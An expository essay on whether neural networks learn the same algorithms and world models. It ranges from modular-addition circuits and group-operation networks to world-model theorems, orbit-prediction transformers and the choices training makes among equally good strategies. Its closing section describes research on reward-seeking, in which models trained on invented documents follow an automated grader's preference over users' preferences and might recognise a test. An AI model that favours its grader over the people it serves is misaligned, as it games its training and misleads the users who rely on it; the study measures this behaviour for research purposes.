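McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks use two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows several small modular sums to replace one large one. For example, 9 + 5 on a 12-hour dial can be worked out from remainders. Dividing 9 and 5 by 3 leaves remainders of 0 and 2, which add up to 2. Dividing them by 4 leaves 1 and 1, which also add up to 2. The answer is 2, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4.

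A dial of 59 can't be split this way because 59 is prime, but a network can do something similar. Suppose that on one of its circles, counting up by one means moving 17 places. Then 0, 7 and 14 are neighbours, because seven moves of 17 places make two full turns plus one place. A neuron that responds to one stretch of this circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers like these. Another circle gives a different set, and the answer is the number that best fits all the sets.

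Using several circles helps by widening the gap between the right answer's score and the others. With one circle, the clock formula gives the right answer a score of 1 and the next best answer 0.994, so a little noise could reverse their order. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used circles with steps of 3, 17 and 44 places. Adding the clock scores from those three gives the right answer 3 and every other answer at most 1.94. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial.

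They tested the idea on many networks, with and without attention and with up to four layers. Simple waves fitted the first-layer neurons well in all of them, and replacing neurons with their fitted waves usually left the accuracy at 100%. Most networks learn a handful of circles, but a one-layer network that receives the numbers in their rawest form learns every possible circle, or 29 for a dial of 59. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares such a network to a majority vote, in which each neuron is biased but the biases cancel out. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even spread of circles in networks that add several wrapped numbers at once.

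In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and deny that the clock algorithm occurs naturally. They examined two of Zhong and colleagues' saved networks, one supposed to use the clock algorithm and the other to average its inputs. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to the neurons tuned to a single circle, and the points formed the disc that averaging produces. So the supposed clock network was also averaging its inputs. Hundreds of newly trained networks of each type showed the same pattern.

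This is good evidence that the two kinds of network begin in nearly the same way, but it doesn't show that they compute the same thing throughout. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated Zhong and colleagues' tests, the one based on shifting the inputs still separated the two groups strongly, though not in every case. They also found that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum of the inputs, as the clock algorithm requires. Perhaps attention lets a network do a little multiplication on top of a method that is mostly averaging.

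Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' broader claim of universality is weaker. Some of their networks receive the two numbers side by side and keep both positions, which takes four coordinates instead of the midpoint's two. They count these as the same kind of solution because the midpoint is a simplified version of the four coordinates and all the networks go from a pair of positions to the position of the sum. But once the numbers are on circles, any network that adds them does that. The two kinds of network also hold different information at this stage. On a 12-hour dial, the four coordinates distinguish 9 and 3 from 2 and 8, which the midpoint can't.

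### How much detail an algorithm includes

Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. Ana and Dan multiplied numbers in different ways, but both could accurately say that they "add up copies of one number". That description leaves out that Dan's method takes far more steps.

McCracken and colleagues define an abstract algorithm as a template that different circuits can carry out, and they acknowledge that clock and pizza circuits can differ a great deal. They place their result at the highest of Marr's levels, which concerns what a system computes rather than how. This may understate their result, since a network that had memorized every sum would compute the same thing without fitting their template.

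In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add numbers using many different learning rules, the procedures that adjust a network's connections. Some rules produced networks that only memorized the examples. The networks that learned to add new pairs all represented the numbers as angles and added the angles, but they spread this computation across very different numbers of neurons. One rule concentrated it in the equivalent of about 154 of a layer's 256 neurons, while a modified version of the rule spread it across about 254.

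Networks that spread the work across many neurons and those that concentrated it in fewer were almost equally accurate. Spreading the work helped networks cope with the loss of random neurons. When the researchers retrained the networks on subtraction, those that concentrated the work learned about twice as fast, largely because they had spare neurons to use.

| Description of the network | Does it separate clock from pizza? | What it helps to predict |
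|---|---|---|
| It adds numbers on a dial | No | Its answers |
| It combines evidence from several circles | No | Roughly how many circles it needs |
| It adds angles, or it averages points | Yes | Which sums it gets wrong with only one circle |
| These particular neurons do the work | Yes, and it also separates networks of the same kind | What happens if someone deletes neurons |

Which row is useful depends on what we want to predict, so we don't need to choose one as the true level. Knowing that a network adds correctly is enough to predict its answers to ordinary sums. Predicting how it will fail, or what it will learn next, requires the lower rows, where networks differ more.

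### Combining shuffles

Modular addition might be unusual in having so few good solutions. A harder test is to find the single shuffle of five cards that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. There are 120 possible shuffles, and the order in which two are applied can change the result. The shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, and the hours on a dial form a simpler one.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such problems by representing each operation as a matrix, a square table of numbers. Multiplying the matrices of two operations gives the matrix of the combined operation. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

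To score a candidate answer for the cards, the network in effect carries out both shuffles, undoes the candidate, and counts how many cards are back where they started. With one common choice of matrices, the score is that number minus 1. The right answer returns all five cards to their starting places and scores 4, while a wrong answer leaves at least two cards out of place and scores at most 2.

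A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices. The simplest set for the shuffles uses only the numbers 1, for shuffles that take an even number of swaps, and −1, for those that take an odd number. Knowing which number applies narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 shuffles. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, this set and the one that counts cards explained 85% of the variation in the scores.

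"A Toy Model of Universality" distinguishes two claims. The strong version is that similar training always produces the same features and circuits, and the weak version is that networks share general principles but carry them out in somewhat arbitrary ways. The paper's results support only the weak version. Networks trained on seven different mathematical groups all seemed to use matrices, but 50 networks that differed only in their random starting point varied in how many sets of matrices they learned and which ones.

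Stander and colleagues then gave a different explanation of the same kind of network, which Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) summarize in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. In this explanation, each neuron checks something like whether the combined shuffle moves card 2 to position 4. Its input from one shuffle depends on where that shuffle puts card 2, and its input from the other depends on which card that shuffle moves into position 4. If the two match, the inputs cancel. Otherwise the neuron can become active, which counts as evidence against the answer being one of the 24 shuffles that move card 2 to position 4. Mathematicians call such a set of shuffles a coset.

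Wu and colleagues found that both teams had identified real structure in the networks. The networks contain sets of points, and the matrices rearrange the points within each set. For the cards, one such set has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and shuffling the cards shuffles the points in the same way. Neurons built from these points have both the matrix structure that Chughtai and colleagues saw and the coset structure that Stander and colleagues saw.

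The combined account also explains why networks learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size. A complete circuit uses one neuron for each ordered pair of points. The more common set needs 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and therefore 100 neurons. Training seems to favor the solution that takes fewer neurons, which could make different networks' algorithms more alike.

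Wu and colleagues put their explanation to an unusually demanding test. If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. They trained 100 networks on the card problem and tried to use their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each. For 45, they could guarantee at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to check every pair of shuffles. For about half, they could guarantee nothing. Many of those networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as leaving out some of the pairs of points.

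When Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation alone into a proof, it guaranteed nothing for any network. The explanation may still be right, because the proof may have been too cautious. Stander and colleagues had supported the explanation with experiments that altered parts of a network. But an explanation can pass that kind of test and still be wrong, because Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same experiments on a network where the coset explanation couldn't be right.

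### When one network has several explanations

So far the question has been whether one explanation fits many networks. The reverse also happens, and it makes algorithms harder to compare.

Suppose a network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. One hidden unit computes a + b, and a second computes a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the first unit minus twice the second. It is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

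One person might say that this network adds modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. The first unit finds the total, and the second subtracts 2 when the total reaches 2. Another person might say that the first unit checks whether at least one input is on, the second checks whether both are, and the output shows whether exactly one is. Both accounts fit every input and explain what each unit does.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Some of these interpretations also passed tests of whether the steps of a proposed algorithm match cause and effect inside the network. The algorithm was therefore not identifiable in the statistical sense,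 because more than one explanation met the standards that researchers normally use.

If two explanations fit one network equally well, there may be no definite answer to whether a second network uses "the same" algorithm. Stricter standards for explanations can help. For example, Wu and colleagues required a short proof of accuracy, which rules out explanations that leave too much unspecified. But that requirement wouldn't help choose between the two accounts of the small network above, because they describe exactly the same calculation.

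Networks can also produce the same output through calculations that really differ. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compared networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, by calculating the colour of every point. The first group came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the second group in the ordinary way to reproduce the same pictures.

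The two networks produced matching pictures, but their internal structures looked very different. In the evolved skull network, changing a single connection could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the face intact. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't follow the parts of the face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure "fractured" because it separately handles things that belong together, such as the two sides of a symmetrical face.

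The output alone would not reveal this difference, because there are no other inputs to try. But the two groups came from very different processes, so the experiment doesn't show how much two ordinarily trained networks would differ. Drawing one fixed picture also puts little pressure on a network to find a tidy method, since it never has to draw, for example, a skull with its mouth open.

### Language models that agree before they decide

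Researchers cannot yet analyze a large language model as completely as a network that does modular addition, so they have to compare language models less directly. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They conclude that the models represent questions in similar ways but reason about them differently.

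The main evidence comes from splitting each model's layers at the first layer where a simple classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. The average similarity between two models, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The drop was large in 89 of the 91 pairs of models.

We would expect this low CKA if the models reasoned differently, but a difference in format could also produce it. Later layers prepare the model's next word, and models with different vocabularies might do that in different formats even if they reasoned identically. Usama and Chang also report a similarity of 0.917 for "deep" layers in a separate analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

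They took all their measurements at the last word-piece of the question, before the model had written anything. Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, and this comparison could miss two models that use the same steps in the same order. The result covers only how models process the end of a question, which is a small part of how they reason.

Usama and Chang found that untrained models with random connections had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. They infer that training makes models less similar, and that the remaining similarity comes largely from shared design and shared patterns in language.

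Part of the 0.864 could come from the way width inflates CKA. With 800 questions and 4,096 numbers per question, pure noise would score about 0.84. Width can't be the whole explanation, because untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours among the questions than trained models did (59% compared with 44%), and chance agreement on that measure is under 1%.

A likely reason is that an untrained model does little more than mix its inputs, so questions with similar wording or length end up close together in every such model. Training could replace this crude similarity with a smaller but more meaningful one. If so, the 0.612 could consist mostly of concepts that both models learned, and would not be what remains of the 0.864. The comparison is a good reason to distrust raw similarity scores, but it doesn't show that training makes models reason less alike.

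Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model's answer would be correct, then applied it to another model, where it was right 66% of the time. When they removed the relevant information from the models, only 1.5% of the answers changed, or 5.5% in a larger test. They conclude that the models share the information but hardly use it. However, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the classifier had found very little shared information. Removing such a weak signal would probably change few answers, however the models reason.

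Third, the models were more similar overall on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). The difference was clear for science and popular misconceptions, almost absent for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where similarity was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, while other subjects allow several routes to the right answer. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, but it implies that successful models should also resemble one another in formal logic and symbol manipulation, which others can test.

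## Whether goals and greater capability force the same model of the world

A broader version of Usama and Chang's suggestion about arithmetic is that today's networks differ because their tasks have been too easy. If so, harder goals and greater ability should push them towards the same model of the world.

### What an agent should notice

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), a mathematical post on the Alignment Forum, models the question as a one-move game. An agent observes the state of the world and must encode it as one of a limited number of messages. It then chooses an action based only on the message, and its payoff depends on the state and the action. The messages represent the agent's abstractions, and the number of messages represents its capacity. If agents with very different goals would all sort the states into messages in the same way, that sorting is a natural abstraction.

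The game is interesting only if capacity is scarce, because with as many possible messages as actions, the message could specify the best action.

Suppose the state is a card from a full pack. One agent's message gives the suit, and another's gives only the colour. The suit is at least as good for every possible goal, because anyone who knows the suit can work out the colour. The statistician David Blackwell proved that one kind of message is at least as good as another for every goal exactly when you could produce the second from the first, perhaps by adding random noise.

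If you can produce the second message from the first, you can copy anything an agent would do with the second, so you can't do worse with the first. For the other direction, suppose the second message allows some pattern of behaviour that the first can't reproduce. The patterns that the first message allows form a convex set, meaning any random mixture of them is also allowed. Because the set is convex, there are payoffs that score the missing pattern above every pattern in it, and an agent with those payoffs prefers the second message.

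Blackwell's ordering leaves most pairs of messages unranked. The suit provides 2 bits and "is it a seven?" provides only 0.39, but an agent that earns money only by spotting sevens needs the second message. Each of the seven ways to sort the four suits into two groups is the best choice for some agent, such as one that earns a prize for naming the card's group. So this bare game has no natural abstraction short of knowing everything. Harwood's board of random squares has the same weakness, because all its structure came from the scoring rule.

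### The good regulator theorem

Goals usually concern some particular part of the world, and this produces a little more agreement. The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. People often take it to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem proves much less, because a controller that always does the same thing also responds to each state in a fixed way.

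Wentworth repaired the theorem, and *Natural Abstraction* restates his version in terms of messages. Suppose payoffs depend on a hidden system, and the agent sees only evidence about it. In the smallest set of messages that serves every goal, two observations share a message exactly when they imply the same probabilities for the hidden system.

For example, a medical test might have six possible results, of which two mean a 10% chance of infection, two mean 50% and two mean 90%. Three messages, one for each probability, are enough for every doctor, however they weigh the drawbacks of treatment. With only two messages, a doctor who treats any patient with a risk above 30% wants to separate the 10% results from the rest, while one who treats only above 70% wants to separate the 90% results.

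The message need not contain the probabilities, because the sorting would be the same if the three risks were 20%, 40% and 60%. A doctor who has to serve any goal must still know what each message means, but the way they respond to it can encode that knowledge.

### Agreement that comes and goes with capacity

Strong natural abstractions become possible when goals are about outcomes and every agent must bring those outcomes about in the same world. One example in *Natural Abstraction* works like a warehouse of locked boxes. The boxes come in every combination of four colours and five symbols. A robot's camera sends a message to its arm, which picks a key. A colour key opens boxes of its colour 99% of the time, and a symbol key always opens boxes with its symbol. Once a box is open, the robot can take any one of ten items. Different robots want different items, but they all need to open the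 box.

Every robot with four messages should report the colour, which opens 99% of the boxes, because reporting four of the symbols would open only 80%. Every robot with five messages should report the symbol, which opens all the boxes. Colour is a strong natural abstraction for robots with four messages, and symbol is one for robots with five. But colour and symbol carry no information about each other, so a robot with five messages has no use for the concept that all the robots with four share.

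In another example, agreement disappears and then returns. Each box now has one of four colours and a picture of one of the ten items. Colour keys work as before. There is also a special key for each combination of colour and picture, which always opens its box but releases only the item in the picture. With four messages, every robot reports the colour. With five, a robot that wants hammers uses the extra message for "red box with a hammer on it", and one that wants lamps uses it for "red box with a lamp on it". They agree again only when they have 40 messages, enough to name every kind of box. (The post gives the figure as 14, which is too low, because each of the 40 kinds needs its own key for some robot.)

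This second case is more favourable to the natural abstraction hypothesis. The robots with more capacity still distinguish the colours and only add detail, which improves their success by at most one percentage point.

The post acknowledges that these worlds were designed to produce these results, so they show what is possible, but not how likely it is. The game also leaves out how much computation agents need, and it does not represent distance or parts, which Wentworth's arguments depend on. Still, the first warehouse shows that even perfect agreement among agents at one level of ability does not imply that more capable agents will use the same concepts.

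### What an agent must know to cope with change

An agent that notices the right facts may also need to know how the world works. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, in an environment where some variables cause others. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable or adding noise to it, and tells the agent what changed. The agent must choose well without retraining.

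Suppose the agent's expected payoff stays within δ of the best possible under any such change or random mixture of changes. Richens and Everitt prove that an outsider could then reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The model covers every variable that influences the payoff, including those the agent can't observe. It is exact at δ = 0. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss some weak causal links. The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment and that the best decision depends on what the environment is like. It also excludes some finely balanced environments in which a variable happens to make no difference to the average payoff.

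A simplified case shows how choices can reveal a model. A forecaster wins a prize for correctly guessing whether a lawn is wet, and we want to know q, the probability that turning on the sprinkler makes it wet. We tell her that someone has turned the sprinkler on but, with probability m, has also covered the lawn to keep it dry. The chance of a wet lawn is now (1 − m)q, so as m rises, she should guess "wet" until this chance falls below one half. If she switches to "dry" at m = 0.375, q must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Her guesses also reveal the direction of causation, because if wet grass triggered the sprinkler instead, turning the sprinkler on by hand would not change her guess.

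### What an agent must know to reach distant goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, obtained a similar result by varying the agent's goals instead of its environment. Here the agent acts repeatedly, and its actions do change the world. The environment has finitely many states, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent can see the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. For every goal made of up to n steps, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

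Let P be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state, and let P̂ be an outsider's estimate from the agent's behaviour. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 100 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,000 steps.

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time. We ask a robot to press it 100 times and to choose beforehand whether to aim for the door opening at most r times or more than r times. When r is small, "more than r" is the better choice. The best choice changes at r = 30, the median number of openings, so an observer who finds where the robot's choice changes learns that the probability is about 30%. A less competent robot may change its choice too early or too late, which makes the estimate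 less precise.

The bound applies only to agents with goals of more than one step. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its action has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent, even if it is optimal.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered models would be accurate. The models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem.

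In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves versions that need only good average performance and allow the agent to choose at random. If an agent picks the wrong side of an 80–20 bet with probability w, it loses w × (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75w of the best possible success rate. An average loss of 3% on such bets therefore means it picks the wrong side 4% of the time. A 51–49 bet reveals much less, because choosing the wrong side barely lowers the agent's success rate.

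Nayebi also covers agents that can't see the full state. Different hidden workings can then produce the same observations, so an outsider can't always recover them. But the agent's memory must still separate histories that call for clearly different bets. Two agents with almost no regret and no unnecessary distinctions in memory must divide histories in the same way wherever the division affects their decisions, apart from a reversible relabelling.

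This theorem comes closer than the others to showing that capable agents must share concepts. It requires both agents to face the same tests and, like the uniqueness result for causal states, it requires minimal memory. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that its goals never test.

### Knowing the probabilities without sharing the concepts

The world-model theorems concern what information an agent's behaviour contains. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. An outsider could extract the same probabilities from the table as from a planner that simulated the future, even though the two would share no format or algorithm.

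The outsider also supplies the list of states. When we ask the robot to bet on the door, we have already decided that "open" and "closed" are the states that matter. The AI that modelled everything as quantum fields could win all of these bets without the concept of a door.

An agent may be able to reach any goal in one environment with incomplete information about it. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent may know that two things always change together without knowing which causes the other. It would need that causal knowledge to cope with changes to the environment. Two agents could therefore be equally good at every goal in a familiar environment but respond differently once somebody interferes with it.

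### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A prediction task can leave out even more. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits long before Isaac Newton explained those shapes with a force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict planets' positions had also learned the force that explains their orbits.

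They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. A network that already modelled orbits in terms of forces should need few examples, but this one predicted the remaining forces poorly.

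Vafa and colleagues also trained the network on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems. The formulas below omit constant factors and use m₁ and m₂ for the masses of the two bodies and r for the distance between them.

| Sample | Formula that fitted the network's predictions |
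|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the network, because a planet's own mass barely affects its path, so even a physicist who saw only the positions would struggle to work out the strength of the force. But the positions give the distance, so the lack of masses can't explain why distance is missing from the formulas.

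Networks trained on the board game Othello suggest that such systems instead learn the distinctions needed to predict the next move and blur others. These networks nearly always proposed legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal next moves right. Similarly, a mind whose goals depend only on the next few symbols can merge causal states.

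### Would wider tasks have closed the gap?

The orbit result doesn't contradict the world-model theorems, which don't apply to the network because it never had to choose an action, pursue a goal or handle a change to the solar system.

A wider set of tasks would have exposed a network that only continued ellipses. Suppose a planet moves in a circle and its sun suddenly loses half its mass. Under Newton's laws, the planet is now moving just fast enough to escape and never come back. A network that continued the old circle would be wrong from then on. If a network predicted well after every change of this kind, its behaviour would have to contain a lot of information about how gravity works. The network might still hold that information as separate rules for different cases, since the theorems don't require one short formula.

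In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) closed much of the gap without widening the task. They traced part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read a circular orbit out of the network's internal map, they got four fuzzy clouds.

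They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. A transformer given many past positions then learned to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it represented forces instead.

Newton's law needs only two positions, which give the planet's velocity, and the force then gives the change in velocity. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse by its shape alone, because its size, elongation and orientation are all unknown, so the restriction made the Keplerian method impractical.

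The physics and the task were the same in both cases, but whether the network learned Kepler's concepts or Newton's depended on how much of the past it was given. This favours the view that concepts depend on the observer, at least when the task is narrow. It also counts against the simplest account of capability, because the network given more of the past was the one that missed the force. Neither group trained an orbit network on a wide range of interventions, so it is untested whether that alone would lead to Newton's law.

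### Do learned world models grow alike?

Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that better models of the same world will become more alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested this on networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. Each system had a fixed vision network, which turned camera images into numbers, and a predictor, which learned how those numbers would change after an action. The vision networks came from three transformer families (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) and one family with an older, convolutional design (ResNet). The predictors all used the same design and learned the same five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze and moving a rope.

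Li and colleagues chose the best all-round planner, which used the smallest DINOv2 network, and measured how many nearest neighbours the other predictors shared with it. The SigLIP and MAE predictors became more similar to it during the first ten rounds of training on most tasks. The predictors usually started out less alike than their vision networks and then grew closer, so the similarity did not come only from those networks.

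The researchers also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters to convert between them. In the maze, the combined systems succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. In a harder task with a wall, the two combinations of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded 62% and 64% of the time, compared with 90% and 86% for the original systems. With MAE's layers first, success fell to 2% or less. Successful splicing is better evidence of shared information than a similarity score, because the second half has to use the first half's output to plan. However, the trained adapters may account for some of the success.

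Between training rounds 10 and 50, the predictors' similarity to the reference system rose in some cases and fell or levelled off in others. The ResNet predictor stayed the least similar throughout, and poor performance can't be the whole reason. In the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the predictors that used the three larger DINOv2 networks, yet those three were the most similar to the reference system. In that task, similarity followed the design of the vision network more closely than the success rate.

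## Which strategy training selects when several would do equally well

The network that predicted planetary orbits could have learned Kepler's method or Newton's, depending on how many past positions the researchers gave it. Someone who knew this in advance could have predicted the outcome without looking inside the network. If training usually selects among equally good strategies in regular ways, the existence of many workable algorithms hinders prediction less than it seems to.

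### A hundred networks with the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found that training seemed to select almost at random among strategies that did equally well. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run used the same pretrained network and the same examples. Only the starting values of the final layer and the random grouping of the examples differed.

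All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the kind they were trained on. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The two sentences use the same words, but the first doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

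A network could do well on the familiar examples by using grammar, or by checking whether the second sentence reuses words from the first. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some of the 100 networks used grammar and others used something close to word matching. Juneja and colleagues found that the two groups lie in separate "basins". If every possible setting of a network's weights is a point on a landscape whose height is the network's error, each basin is a valley, and getting from one to the other means passing through settings with higher error. More training on the same examples would therefore be unlikely to turn a word-matching network into a grammatical one.

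Researchers call a task underspecified when several strategies get the same training score but would behave differently in other cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues treated this as a problem for the whole field in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The grid layouts on which Mapper and Stepper made identical moves were underspecified in this sense.

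McCoy and colleagues suggested that a learner with few built-in biases favors many solutions equally, and that stronger biases might reduce the variation in which one it learns. To predict which of several equally good strategies training will select, we therefore need to know the learner's biases.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue in a maze

More recent work suggests that some of these preferences are regular enough to model. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Each agent had to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a series of mazes. An agent that succeeds might be heading for crosses, for red things or only for red crosses. These three strategies earn the same reward when the maze contains no other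 objects.

The researchers trained 12 agents on a single goal and another 96 on one goal followed by a second. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, without having trained it how to choose between them. The mazes covered all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, and the researchers recorded which object each agent reached first.

The choices were still fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score, s, and modelled the chance of an agent choosing A over B as

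1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, this formula predicts that it will pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences learned from the first goal also persisted after training on the second, and the order of the two goals could change the result considerably. Suppose an agent learns to reach red crosses and then black crosses. Its preference for crosses already earns the reward in the second stage, so it develops a weaker preference for black than it would if the two goals had nothing in common.

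Brown and Young turned this into a forecasting method. They describe an agent by a few numbers, such as how strongly it favours crosses or the colour red, and simulate how training would adjust those numbers to earn more reward. The method predicted behaviour well, even for kinds of training history they had not used to fit it.

This is encouraging, but the mazes are tiny and the features are obvious to a person. The method also predicts only which object an agent will pursue, not how it finds a route. Two agents with the same preference for crosses could plan differently, one like Mapper and the other like Stepper.

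### Four pressures on the choice

Researchers have proposed several general pressures that might decide between equally good strategies in larger systems, including simplicity. If each extra bit in a strategy's description halved the chance that a network would learn it, a strategy ten bits longer than its rival would be 1,024 times less likely. A preference for simplicity would favour one rule over a list of special cases. It may also explain why networks trained to combine shuffles tended to learn a circuit of 25 neurons rather than one of 100. But what counts as simple depends on the learner. "Red" and "cross" are equally simple ideas to us, yet Brown and Young's networks, which had a design common in image recognition, mostly generalised by shape.

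A strategy also has to be easy to find. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that reinforcement learning can only reward what the system tries. If a strategy turns up once in a million attempts, a run of 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of including it. A strategy that is common at the start gets more practice, which can make it more successful and therefore more common still. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a "rich-get-richer" dynamic and predicts that a system's earlier training will have a lasting influence on its later strategies, as it did in the mazes.

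Speed matters when training penalises long computations. Suppose a habit solves 90% of problems in 100 words of written reasoning, and careful planning solves 95% in 400 words. With a reward of 1 per solved problem and a penalty of 0.001 per word, the average reward is 0.80 for the habit and 0.55 for planning. If the penalty is 0.0001 per word, planning has the higher average, 0.91 compared with 0.89. In this example, the prediction depends on a number that the developer chooses and could tell us.

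The last pressure is breadth of use. A strategy that works on every kind of task can get stronger throughout training, while a trick that works on one kind of task gets stronger only when that kind comes up. Training on many kinds of tasks should therefore produce general strategies.

The pressures can conflict. Working out how someone will grade an answer is useful on almost any task, but it takes time, and a system may rarely do it at first. If we don't know how strong each pressure is, we can explain any result afterwards by naming the pressure that favoured it, but we can't reliably predict the result.

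### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Developers train language models on tasks such as programming by having an automated grader score their answers. A model might learn to do what its users want or to do whatever the grader rewards, and its behavior is the same either way as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and gives a way to distinguish it from the first.

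In one experiment, two copies of a model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy uses the marks that its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

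Both parts of this design matter. If the researchers stated the grader's preference in a prompt instead of in documents, the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. If the documents mentioned only the grader, the model might assume that users wanted the same thing, as Højmark and colleagues saw in early trials.

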